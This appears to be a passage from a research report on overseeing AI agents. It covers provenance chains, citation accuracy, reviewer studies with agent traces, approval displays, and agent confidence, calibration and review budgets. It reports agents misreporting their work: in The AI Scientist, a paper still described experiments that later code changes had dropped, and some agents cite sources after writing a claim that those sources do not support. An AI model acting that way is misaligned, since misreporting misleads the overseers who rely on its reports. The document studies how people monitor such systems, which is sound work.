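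A checker that compares each version with the one before may approve every step, because each change is small. It should compare the final claim with the original passage, which is possible only if the chain still contains that passage. The pipeline could also store the trial's size, date and dwelling type in separate fields, and refuse a handoff if any field is empty. Stated confidence can be lost or inflated between stages in a similar way.

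The work itself can also change what a claim means while the wording stays the same. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) calls the result "claim drift", an unresolved mismatch between an accepted claim and its evidence. For example, a researcher proposes adding a component to a model, but the agent that writes the code replaces an existing component instead. The resulting score is genuine, but it comes from testing the replacement rather than the proposed addition.

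Rasheed and colleagues describe a similar failure in The AI Scientist. The plan was to test a method under several settings, but later changes to the code left only one, and the paper still described the full set. A chain that began with the experiment's results would miss this error, so it has to include the original plan for a checker to compare with what the agent ran.

### Citations attached after the answer

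A citation suggests that the writer read the source before making the claim. But an agent can write a sentence from memory and then search for something to cite, and the finished page will look the same as if it had read the source first.

The search that comes afterwards is likely to find something, because many search tools rank documents by how similar they are to the query. Rasheed and colleagues point out that a search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" will return papers that mention both, including those that found no effect. Similarly, an agent that looked for a source for "£8,200 per home" would find the survey, and the citation would seem to confirm the figure. Rasheed and colleagues regard this as a fundamental flaw that better models can't fix. That seems too strong, because an agent can read the papers after the search and reject those that don't support the claim.

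The larger problem is that an agent that already has an answer needs only one source that agrees and has no reason to record the ones that don't. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 comparison of the two approaches by Saxena and colleagues. The comparison found a trade-off between how many claims received a citation and how many citations were correct.

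A timestamped record can show whether the agent retrieved a passage before or after it wrote the claim. A citation found afterwards may still be correct, but it deserves a closer check. Retrieving the passage first doesn't prove that it influenced the claim, because an agent can retrieve a document, ignore it and answer from memory. For the manager, whether the passage supports the claim matters more than how the agent arrived at it.

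### How often citations support their claims

Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC checked the citations in reports that 14 models wrote on 130 research questions after searching the web. A program extracted each citation and the sentences it applied to, fetched the cited page and tested whether the link worked. A model then judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

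| Model | Link worked | Page was relevant | Page supported the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

These citations almost always link to a working page on the right subject, but that is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. The survey behind the £8,200 figure would also have passed the first two tests, for a working link and a relevant subject.

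More searching made the citations less reliable. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of times two of the models could use their tools. For GPT-5.4, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 78.6% with two uses to 16.7% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers suggest that models confuse facts from different sources when they have too many. The results fit that explanation, but longer searches may also lead to longer reports with more difficult claims.

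The method may exaggerate the problem. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences, including some it may not have been intended to support. The method also counted claims as unsupported when the judge was uncertain about them. The model that judged relevance received at most 5,000 characters of each page. If the same limit applied to judging facts, evidence beyond that point would have counted as missing.

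*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two other tests, which produced quite different figures. In DeepResearch Bench (2025), between 78% and 94% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. In the more recent DRACO test, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench and tested newer models, yet found lower scores. The scoring rules probably explain much of the difference, so citation rates from different tests are not directly comparable.

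The PwC study tested models from early 2026 or before, and their successors may do better. But even when 94% of citations support their claims, a report with 50 citations would contain about three that don't.

### What reviewers do with an agent's record

A person can use a provenance chain only if they can find the relevant part of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent uses a web browser on a person's behalf. It displays a trace that lists the agent's steps with explanations and screenshots.

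In the first study, participants supervised the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had not found the price for a child and estimated it instead. All participants had access to the trace, but only three of these six noticed the estimate, and none of the three found the correct answer. Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

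The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written summary linked its statements to screenshots, like citations. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. These figures are only suggestive, because each display was used with different tasks and participants spent the most time on the specification.

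People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst. A sensible process can contain one bad step, as in the boiler report, and a summary of the process hides that step.

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Participants could click on a requirement or an assumption to see the evidence for it. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and used the new display for half of the tasks and the original one for the rest. The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

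| | Original display | New display | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when an error was found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when an error was missed, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected with the original display. The new display therefore seems to have saved time without helping participants find more errors, but with only 24 wrong answers per display, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

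The rise in confidence is worrying because a confident reviewer is less likely to look again or ask a colleague. It is also uncertain, because it is based on only 11 missed errors with each display and the interval almost reaches zero. One possible cause is the green tick beside each requirement marked as complete. The researchers prepared these ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met also had a tick. A provenance chain that takes its information from the agent would have the same weakness.

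The setting may have hidden some of the benefit. Participants had a browser and about five minutes for each answer, and many redid the task themselves. People with less time would have to depend more on the display, so they might gain more from it or be more easily misled by it.

### Whether citations make people more trusting

Some participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer because evidence was present. One explained that the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others believed they had checked thoroughly but hadn't opened all the screenshots.

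A participant also observed that citations lead the reader to the same sources the agent used. The reader can confirm that a page supports the agent's claim, but learns nothing about pages the agent never opened. In the boiler report, following the citation would be enough to catch the wrong price, because the right one is in the next row, but it would not show whether a newer survey existed.

These comments suggest that visible evidence can reassure people who haven't read it, but they don't show how large the effect is. All the displays in the study contained some evidence, so the researchers could not compare the same answer with and without citations. An experiment to measure the effect would give people identical wrong answers with no citations, with citations that expose the error, or with citations to relevant pages that don't settle the matter. If the third group accepted more wrong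 answers than the first, the citations would be making people less careful. The experiment should also record who opened the sources, because citations might help people who read the sources but mislead those who don't.

### Showing the consequence of an action

A record of earlier steps can also help people decide whether to approve an action. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and later asks permission to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

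*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of presenting such requests to 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one display and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. The most basic display briefly described the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of earlier events. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for instance that the file was built from raw invoice data.

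| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and chronological log | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts with the consequence stated | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell from 55% with the short description to 32.5% with the log. But the display with the log also repeated the user's instruction, which may account for some of the benefit and is much easier to provide than a full history. For the boiler report, this would mean printing the manager's question about houses next to the unit cost and its source passage.

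Unsafe approvals were lower still, at 24%, when the display stated the consequence, but chance could explain the difference. After statistical adjustment, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People decided about five seconds faster than with the log. They also approved two fewer legitimate actions, but that difference is too small to show whether the display made them more reluctant to approve actions in general.

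Stating the consequence did not help when the problem depended on a connection across several earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either display. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file passed through several others. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing such histories step by step.

The volunteers also had more reason to be alert than most reviewers, because half of their requests were unsafe. Someone who approves hundreds of harmless requests for each dangerous one may stop reading the consequence too. All the statements in the study were correct. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing what happens when one is wrong, since a reviewer who has come to rely on the summary may not open the events behind it.

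## Can an agent's stated confidence be trusted?

An agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to how often it succeeds. In one test, leading coding agents estimated the chance that their finished work was right at 61% to 77% on average, but it was right in only 22% to 35% of cases. Stated confidence can still help to sort finished work, because on long research tasks right answers usually had higher final confidence than wrong ones. Halfway through the same tasks, however, confidence predicted success only slightly better than chance.

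### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the outputs it gives 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well its scores rank right outputs above wrong ones. An agent that is right 80% of the time and gives every output 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the housing association's manager decide which reports to doubt. Another agent might give 40% to every right output and 30% to every wrong one. Its scores would be poorly calibrated but would perfectly separate right outputs from wrong ones.

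Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They group outputs with similar confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and the share that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (group's share of all outputs) × |share right − average confidence|.

Suppose an agent states 90% confidence in 60 outputs, of which 45 are right, and 60% confidence in another 40, of which 24 are right. The first group is right 75% of the time, which is 0.15 below its stated confidence. The second is right 60% of the time, so it has no gap. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the outputs gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

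The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The agent with an ECE of 0.09 has an AUROC of only about 0.58, because 15 of its 31 wrong outputs are in the high-confidence group. The agent that always says 80% has a perfect ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5.

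ECE also depends on how researchers group predictions. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that this choice can change which method looks best, so small differences between studies mean little.

### How each kind of score is obtained

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next one. If the model's provider reveals these probabilities, averaging those of the chosen tokens gives a score that takes little computation. But this score measures how predictable the wording was. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, and a model that divides its probability between them can get a low score even when it gives other answers almost no probability. Conversely, an agent that copies "£8,200" from its notes will probably give those tokens a high probability,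 whether or not the price applies to houses.

The simplest way to get an agent's confidence is to ask for a number, which works with any model. The numbers tend to be too high, and sometimes they hardly vary. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's estimates of its chance of success averaged 99% before it started a set of coding tasks, but it solved 22% of them.

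A third method runs the same task several times and treats agreement between the answers as confidence. Eight runs cost about eight times as much as one, and repeating a task that sends a payment would send the payment again. The method also gives high confidence to any mistake the model makes consistently.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, compared these methods on long research tasks. The figures below are AUROCs at the end of the run for one of their models, GLM-4.7:

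| Score | Web searches in English | Web searches in Chinese | Expert exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number at the last step | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Token probabilities at the last step | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Agreement in meaning across eight runs | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The stated confidence score did best on the web searches, even though it took far less computation than eight runs. Agreement did better on the exam questions, and Li and colleagues found the same for the other model they tested this way.

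A separate scoring model reads the task and the output and estimates how likely the output is to be right. It has the same weaknesses as any model used as a checker, including making some of the same errors as the model it checks. Ding and colleagues mention an early case, the chemistry agent ChemCrow, whose developers reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when evaluating its own work.

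A program can also calculate a confidence score from the whole run, using signals such as failed tool calls, the number of steps or sudden changes in token probabilities. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) reduced the token probabilities from each run to 48 numbers, including measures of how much the probabilities varied within a step and how they changed between steps. They then trained a simple statistical model on runs with known results to learn which numbers were associated with success.

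On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this method had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 for the agents' stated confidence. On an even harder exam, the method reduced ECE from 0.66 to 0.03 but raised AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.64. Its confidence scores were much closer to the true success rate there, but little better at showing which answers were wrong. The comparison favours the new method because it had learned from labelled runs, while the stated confidence was uncorrected.

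Signals from the whole run may work for one kind of task and fail for another. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues on simulated household tasks, the number of steps so far predicted the result better than the agent's own estimate did (AUROC 0.76 versus 0.53). Failing runs took longer than successful ones. When a different model answered questions that needed only two or three steps, the step count predicted the result no better than chance.

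### How coding agents' estimates compare with their results

Older results on single questions were more encouraging. Several studies, including OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, found that the probability a model gave to a multiple-choice answer roughly matched its chance of being right. A 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues found the same for large models under suitable prompts. According to Lin and colleagues, the Kadavath study also found that further training on human feedback could make models' stated confidence less reliable and more overconfident. An agent has a harder prediction to make because its success depends on a long series of actions and on what its tools return.

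Kaddour and colleagues tested this with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. For each task, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, during it and after seeing the finished code. In another version, the agent had to search for bugs in the finished code before giving its estimate.

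| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| ECE before the work | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ECE after the work | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after a search for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

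All three models were heavily overconfident, and seeing the finished code did not help them rank the results; if anything, it made the ranking slightly worse. In one task, which required adding a dark-mode option to a web browser, the agent gave a 45% chance of success before the work began because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting that it could not look up. After reading plausible code, it gave 82%, but the code failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the model from the difficulty of the task.

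The overconfidence is well established for these tasks, but the differences in AUROC are uncertain. Gemini solved only 22 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT's post-task AUROC is 0.46 to 0.70.

Estimates during the work were no more useful. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly further on tasks Claude went on to solve than on those it failed. A manager who stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped many that would have succeeded.

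Searching for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT, it lowered the estimates for good and bad code by almost the same amount, so they became more cautious but no better at distinguishing the two. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further for bad code, which would be an improvement, but chance could explain the difference.

### Why confidence says little until the end of a long task

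Li and colleagues asked five open-weight models (which anyone can download) to state their confidence at every step of tasks that took up to 80 tool calls. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, the success rate was 31% and the ECE was 0.46. None of the single-run scores they tested had an average AUROC above 0.60 at that point, and all were still below 0.70 when 90% of the run was over. At the last step, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.85, but its ECE was still 0.34, so the final figures were useful for ranking but not as probabilities.

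One likely reason is that agents often change direction. In the English web searches, 87% of runs included at least one change, and the average was 8.5. An agent that reports 70% confidence while following one lead may drop that lead two steps later, and the 70% then refers to an abandoned search. Confidence reported just before the last change of direction had almost no relation to the result, while confidence reported five steps after it had a moderate one. This fits the explanation, but the later steps are also closer to the answer, which could improve the estimates by itself.

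Coding tasks also fit the explanation. Agents changed direction less often on these tasks, perhaps because the files they had already edited limited what they could do next. For the three models tested, AUROC halfway through a task was between 0.66 and 0.78.

Lin and colleagues found that underconfidence early in a run and overconfidence late in it can cancel out in an overall calibration score. Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions that required facts from several articles, and estimated at each step whether its final answer would be right. Its early estimates were about 10 percentage points too low and its late ones about 29 points too high, but its overall expected calibration error (ECE) was a modest 0.125. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (72% compared with 66%) but was worse calibrated, with overconfidence at every step and an ECE of 0.248.

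The household tasks allowed up to 50 steps. Over the last ten, the average confidence estimate was 42 points too high for Qwen3.5-9B and 83 points too high for Llama-3.1-8B. Most runs that last so long have gone wrong, but the agents did not lower their estimates enough. Llama's AUROC was 0.29, so its estimates were usually higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. These are small models, and Lin and colleagues tested their one leading commercial model only on the short questions, so current agents may do better on long tasks.

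### Recalibration on labelled cases

If an agent has been right 75% of the time when it stated 90% confidence, a program can change 90% to 75% before anyone sees it. This is called recalibration, and it requires a set of outputs that someone has already marked right or wrong.

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues described in 2017 for neural networks that classify single inputs, is a simple example. For a yes-or-no outcome, it raises the odds to the power 1/*T* and chooses the *T* that best fits the labelled cases. With *T* = 2, a score of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1), and a score of 60% becomes about 55%. For the agent with an ECE of 0.09, this reduces the error to about 0.02. It corrects the 90% group exactly but makes the score for the 60% group, which was already right, slightly too low. More flexible methods can fit each group separately, but they need more labelled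 cases.

Recalibration can correct confidence scores without many labels. In the test with 300 questions, 25 labelled runs were enough to improve calibration in about three quarters of trials, and 200 were enough in almost all. But standard methods keep the scores in the same order, so they can't make them better at separating successful runs from failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated GPT's estimates and reduced their ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC stayed at only 0.58.

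A low ECE can be misleading. Recalibration cut Llama's ECE on the household tasks from 0.65 to less than 0.001 by replacing nearly every estimate with about 11%, the average success rate across all the estimates. The new estimates were therefore useless for identifying which runs would succeed.

A correction also stops working when the relation between scores and results changes. If a new model is right 88% of the time when its score is 90%, the old correction will lower that score to 75%, which is too low. If the model stays the same but the tasks get harder, and it is right only 50% of the time when its score is 90%, the corrected score of 75% is still much too high. A new prompt could have similar effects.

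Lin and colleagues did not apply one model's correction to another, but their results suggest that doing so could make estimates worse. Early in the household tasks, Qwen's estimates were 12 points too low and Llama's were 30 points too high, so a correction learned from Qwen would have raised Llama's estimates further. Even with one model, using the same correction for all steps can fail. On the 300 questions, this reduced Qwen2.5's overall ECE to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at the end of runs almost unchanged.

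Some corrections may transfer better. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of their method on several sets of tasks and report that it had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared on GAIA, a set of open-ended tasks left out of its training. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) instead trains the agent itself, rewarding step-by-step estimates that match the final result. With either approach, an organisation would need new labelled cases after changing the model, prompt or type of work, because the scores alone won't show whether the correction still works.

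### Twenty steps that each succeed 95% of the time

A pipeline can fail often even if each step is reliable. If a run needs all 20 of its steps to succeed, and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole run has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of success. This assumes that failures are independent and that nothing repairs them.

Dependence between steps can raise or lower the figure. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time. If both succeed when the same coin lands heads, the run succeeds 50% of the time, not the 25% that multiplication gives. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the run never succeeds. In both cases, a confidence of 50% at each step is perfectly calibrated. By the same reasoning, the success rate for the 20 steps could be anywhere from 0%, if no two steps fail in the same run, to 95%, if all the steps fail in the same runs.

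The correct calculation multiplies conditional probabilities. If *λₜ* is the chance that step *t* fails when all the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance that a run of *T* steps succeeds is

(1 − *λ*₁) × (1 − *λ*₂) × … × (1 − *λ*_T).

In the household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's mistakes tended to occur in the same runs. Lin and colleagues counted a step as a mistake if it took the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a prediction that 49% of runs would contain no mistake, but 62% contained none. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

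Repairing failures also helps. If the pipeline detects and fixes half of them, the effective success rate of each step rises to 97.5%, and all 20 steps succeed about 60% of the time. If it fixes four in five, all 20 succeed 82% of the time.

However, an agent can repair a mistake too late to finish its task. In household runs that contained a mistake, the agents later returned to where they had been about 60% of the time, but only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues say that undoing the damage left the agents too few steps. Harder tasks may also have caused both the mistakes and the failures. The agents' confidence gave little warning, averaging about 85% for the action that was their first mistake.

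Small calibration errors grow in the same way. If an agent states 95% confidence in each of 20 steps but is right only 90% of the time, multiplying its scores gives a 36% chance that every step is right, when the true chance is 12%. Lin and colleagues measured this effect with chains of four unrelated questions. Expected calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for the multiplied scores.

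*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes three other ways to summarise a run, using the last step's confidence, the lowest or the average. If 19 steps have 95% confidence and an early one has 30%, the last-step score is 95%, the average is about 92% and the lowest is 30%. Multiplying all 20 gives 11%. For the boiler report, where one bad step spoiled the result, the last-step score would be the most misleading, followed by the average. The lowest would at least show where to look.

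### Uncertainty lost at handoffs

An agent's doubt about a conclusion is lost if it passes on only the conclusion. For example, the search agent might give a 60% chance that £8,200 is the price per house, but write only the price in its notes. The analysis agent might then report 99% confidence in its multiplication, and the writing agent 98% in its paragraph. Both may be right about their own steps. But if the manager sees "98%" beside the £11.5 million, he will take it as the chance that the budget is right, even though that chance can hardly be more than 60%.

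The final score should therefore cover the whole claim, including everything it depends on. Each stage would need to pass on the earlier score with a label saying what it refers to, just as it should pass on a qualification such as "in one small trial". The labels matter because scores from the same agent can err in opposite directions. Late in the household tasks, Qwen's confidence in its next action was 31 points too low, while its estimate of final success was 42 points too high. Without labels, a later stage could not determine which score to raise and which to lower.

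One proposal goes further and has every component pass on a full probability distribution, which the pipeline combines with the others. Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers and found no agent system that did this. Agreement between stages is not a substitute, because an agent that accepts an earlier conclusion adds no new evidence for it.

Passing on uncertainty helps only if the first agent was uncertain. If the search agent overlooked the word "flat", it might have given the price a confidence score of 95%, and passing that score on accurately would have made the manager more confident in the wrong budget.

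### What people think a model knows

Most readers never see a confidence score and judge an answer from its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people do this badly. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities and did not show to the participants.

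| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities were a much better guide. People also tended to overestimate how often GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were right on the multiple-choice questions.

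A second experiment, with 179 people, varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at recognising wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". This could matter for agents, whose reports are often long and fluent even when a figure in them is wrong.

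People gave lower estimates of an answer's chance of being correct when its explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately. But the participants did not choose better answers themselves. Most had no specialist knowledge, so knowing that an answer was doubtful did not help them find the right one.

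These models are several generations old, and the questions had short answers. The researchers also chose questions across the full range of model confidence, which probably made it easier to rank right answers above wrong ones than it would be in ordinary use. Matching the wording to the score also works only if the score is reliable. If the coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' test had put their estimates into words, they would have described most of their failed work confidently.

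## Which outputs should a person review?

A person should review an output if the loss they can expect to prevent is greater than the cost of the review. This depends on more than confidence, because an unlikely error in a payment can matter more than a likely one in a draft. When there isn't time to check everything carefully, reviewing the least confident outputs can find several times as many errors as skimming them all, as long as low scores are a good guide to which outputs are wrong. But this misses errors the agent was confident about, so the reviewer should also check some outputs chosen at random.

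### The review rule

Suppose a company's agents approve invoices from suppliers, and a person can check any invoice before the payment goes out. Let *c* be the probability that the agents' decision is right, *L* the loss from a wrong one, *h* the reviewer's catch rate and *r* the cost of a review. The rule is the one for the housing manager's checks (where *c* stood for cost), with 1 − *c* as the probability of an error. A review pays on average if

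(1 − *c*) × *L* × *h* > *r*.

The manager had one error rate for all his reports, but a confidence score gives each output its own.

If a wrong payment costs $2,000, the reviewer catches 80% of errors and a review costs $20, the company should review every invoice with a confidence below

1 − *r* / (*L* × *h*) = 1 − 20/1,600 = 98.75%.

At 95% confidence, a $20 review prevents $80 of loss on average. At 99% it prevents $16, which is less than the review costs.

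Reviewers also reject some correct outputs. If they reject 5% of correct outputs and each wrong rejection costs $100 in delays, a review has to prevent almost $5 more in losses to be worthwhile, and the threshold drops to about 98.4%. False alarms matter more when errors are rare, because then nearly every output the reviewer sees is correct.

The catch rate and the cost both depend on what the reviewer sees. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people caught 45% of unsafe actions with a short description and 67.5% with the user's instruction and a full log, but they took 22 seconds longer with the log. At $60 an hour, the extra time costs 37 cents, so the log would be worth showing when the expected loss, (1 − *c*) × *L*, was above about $1.65, ignoring the few extra legitimate actions that people refused. People also found the log harder work, rating it 44.3 on average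 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 27.3 for the short description. Over a long day, that effort might lower the catch rate.

A review can also be nearly worthless if the person sees too little. Ding and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback after seeing only its program's output. The agent never fully completed a task, because the output did not show where the fault was. Showing people the code as well solved this problem.

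### What an inflated score does

Suppose the agents state 99% confidence in a group of invoices but are right about only 90% of them. If the company trusts the score, it expects each review to prevent an average of $16 in losses, so it skips the reviews. Each review would actually prevent an average of $160. Over 100 such invoices, the company saves $2,000 in review costs but lets through ten errors. Reviewers would have caught eight of them, preventing $16,000 in losses.

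An inflated score changes the decision only if the inflation pushes it over the threshold. The coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' test were badly overconfident about their finished work, but their average estimates were all below 80%. The company would review work with scores that low, so the overconfidence would do no harm here. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average estimate of 99%, which is above the threshold, so its many failures would have passed without review.

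Calibration matters most near the confidence threshold for human review, where it is also hard to measure. Among 200 invoices, an agent that is right 98% of the time makes about four errors, and one that is right 99.5% of the time makes about one. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size.

### Stakes and reversibility

With the same reviewer, the threshold depends heavily on the loss:

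| Loss from an error | Review if confidence is below |
|---|---|
| $20 | Never worth reviewing |
| $200 | 87.5% |
| $2,000 | 98.75% |
| $20,000 | 99.875% |

An agent's confidence score is unlikely to be accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, so where an error could cause the largest losses, the practical policy is for a person to review every output, whatever its score. Where an error could cause only the smallest losses, a person doesn't need to review the output even if the agent is unsure, although many small errors with the same cause can add up to a large loss.

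Reversibility affects the rule through *L*. Suppose an agent is 97% confident that it may delete a database table. If the table has no backup and losing it would cost $20,000, a review prevents $480 of loss on average. If somebody can restore it for $200, a review prevents less than $5. Only the first request needs human review, even though both have the same confidence score.

An error is reversible only if somebody notices it in time. If there is a 50% chance that nobody notices the deletion before the backup expires, the average loss is $10,100 and the request needs a review after all.

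### A fixed budget of 100 reviews

Most organisations have too few reviewers to check every output below a threshold. Suppose the company's agents process 1,000 invoices a week and get 20 wrong. Its reviewers have time to check 100 invoices carefully, and they catch 80% of the errors in those. They could instead look at all 1,000 and spend a tenth as long on each. Suppose they then catch only 14% of the errors, about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked.

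| Policy | Errors among the invoices reviewed | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried review of all 1,000 | 20 | 2.8 |
| Careful review of 100 chosen at random | 2 | 1.6 |
| Careful review of the 100 least confident | 12 | 9.6 |

Careful review of a random tenth of the invoices does worse than hurried review of all of them. Careful review does much better when the confidence scores determine which tenth to review, because the example assumes that the 100 invoices with the lowest scores contain 12 of the 20 errors. If the scores only separated those 100 invoices from the rest, their AUROC would be about 0.76.

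Actual scores may be better than this, as they were at the end of long research tasks, or little better than chance, as they were when the coding agents judged their finished code. If the scores were no better than chance, the 100 least confident invoices would contain about two errors, and reviewers would find 1.6. Those invoices would need to contain at least 3.5 errors to match the hurried review. An organisation should therefore measure how well the scores discriminate between right and wrong outputs in its own work before it relies on them to route outputs to reviewers. Recalibration won't help, because it usually leaves the invoices in the same order.

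If the possible losses differ, reviewers should start with the outputs where a review prevents the most expected loss for the time it takes. The expected loss prevented is (1 − *c*) × *L* × *h*, where *c* is the confidence, *L* is the loss if the output is wrong, and *h* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error. If *h* is 80%, reviewing a $50,000 payment with 97% confidence prevents $1,200 of loss on average, while reviewing a $200 payment with 60% confidence prevents $64, so the larger payment would come well before the smaller one.

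The company can also use the rule to check whether its review budget is large enough. If each error costs $2,000, the 100 reviews cost $2,000 and prevent $19,200 of loss. Reviewing the other 900 invoices would cost $18,000 and catch 6.4 of the remaining eight errors, preventing only $12,800 of loss, so the company is right to stop at 100. If each error cost $5,000, the extra reviews would prevent $32,000 of loss, and the company should find more reviewers.

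However, this calculation uses the number of errors among the other 900 invoices, which the company cannot know. Its reviewers see only the invoices that the agents doubted, so its records would look the same if the other 900 contained 80 errors instead of eight.

### Random audits

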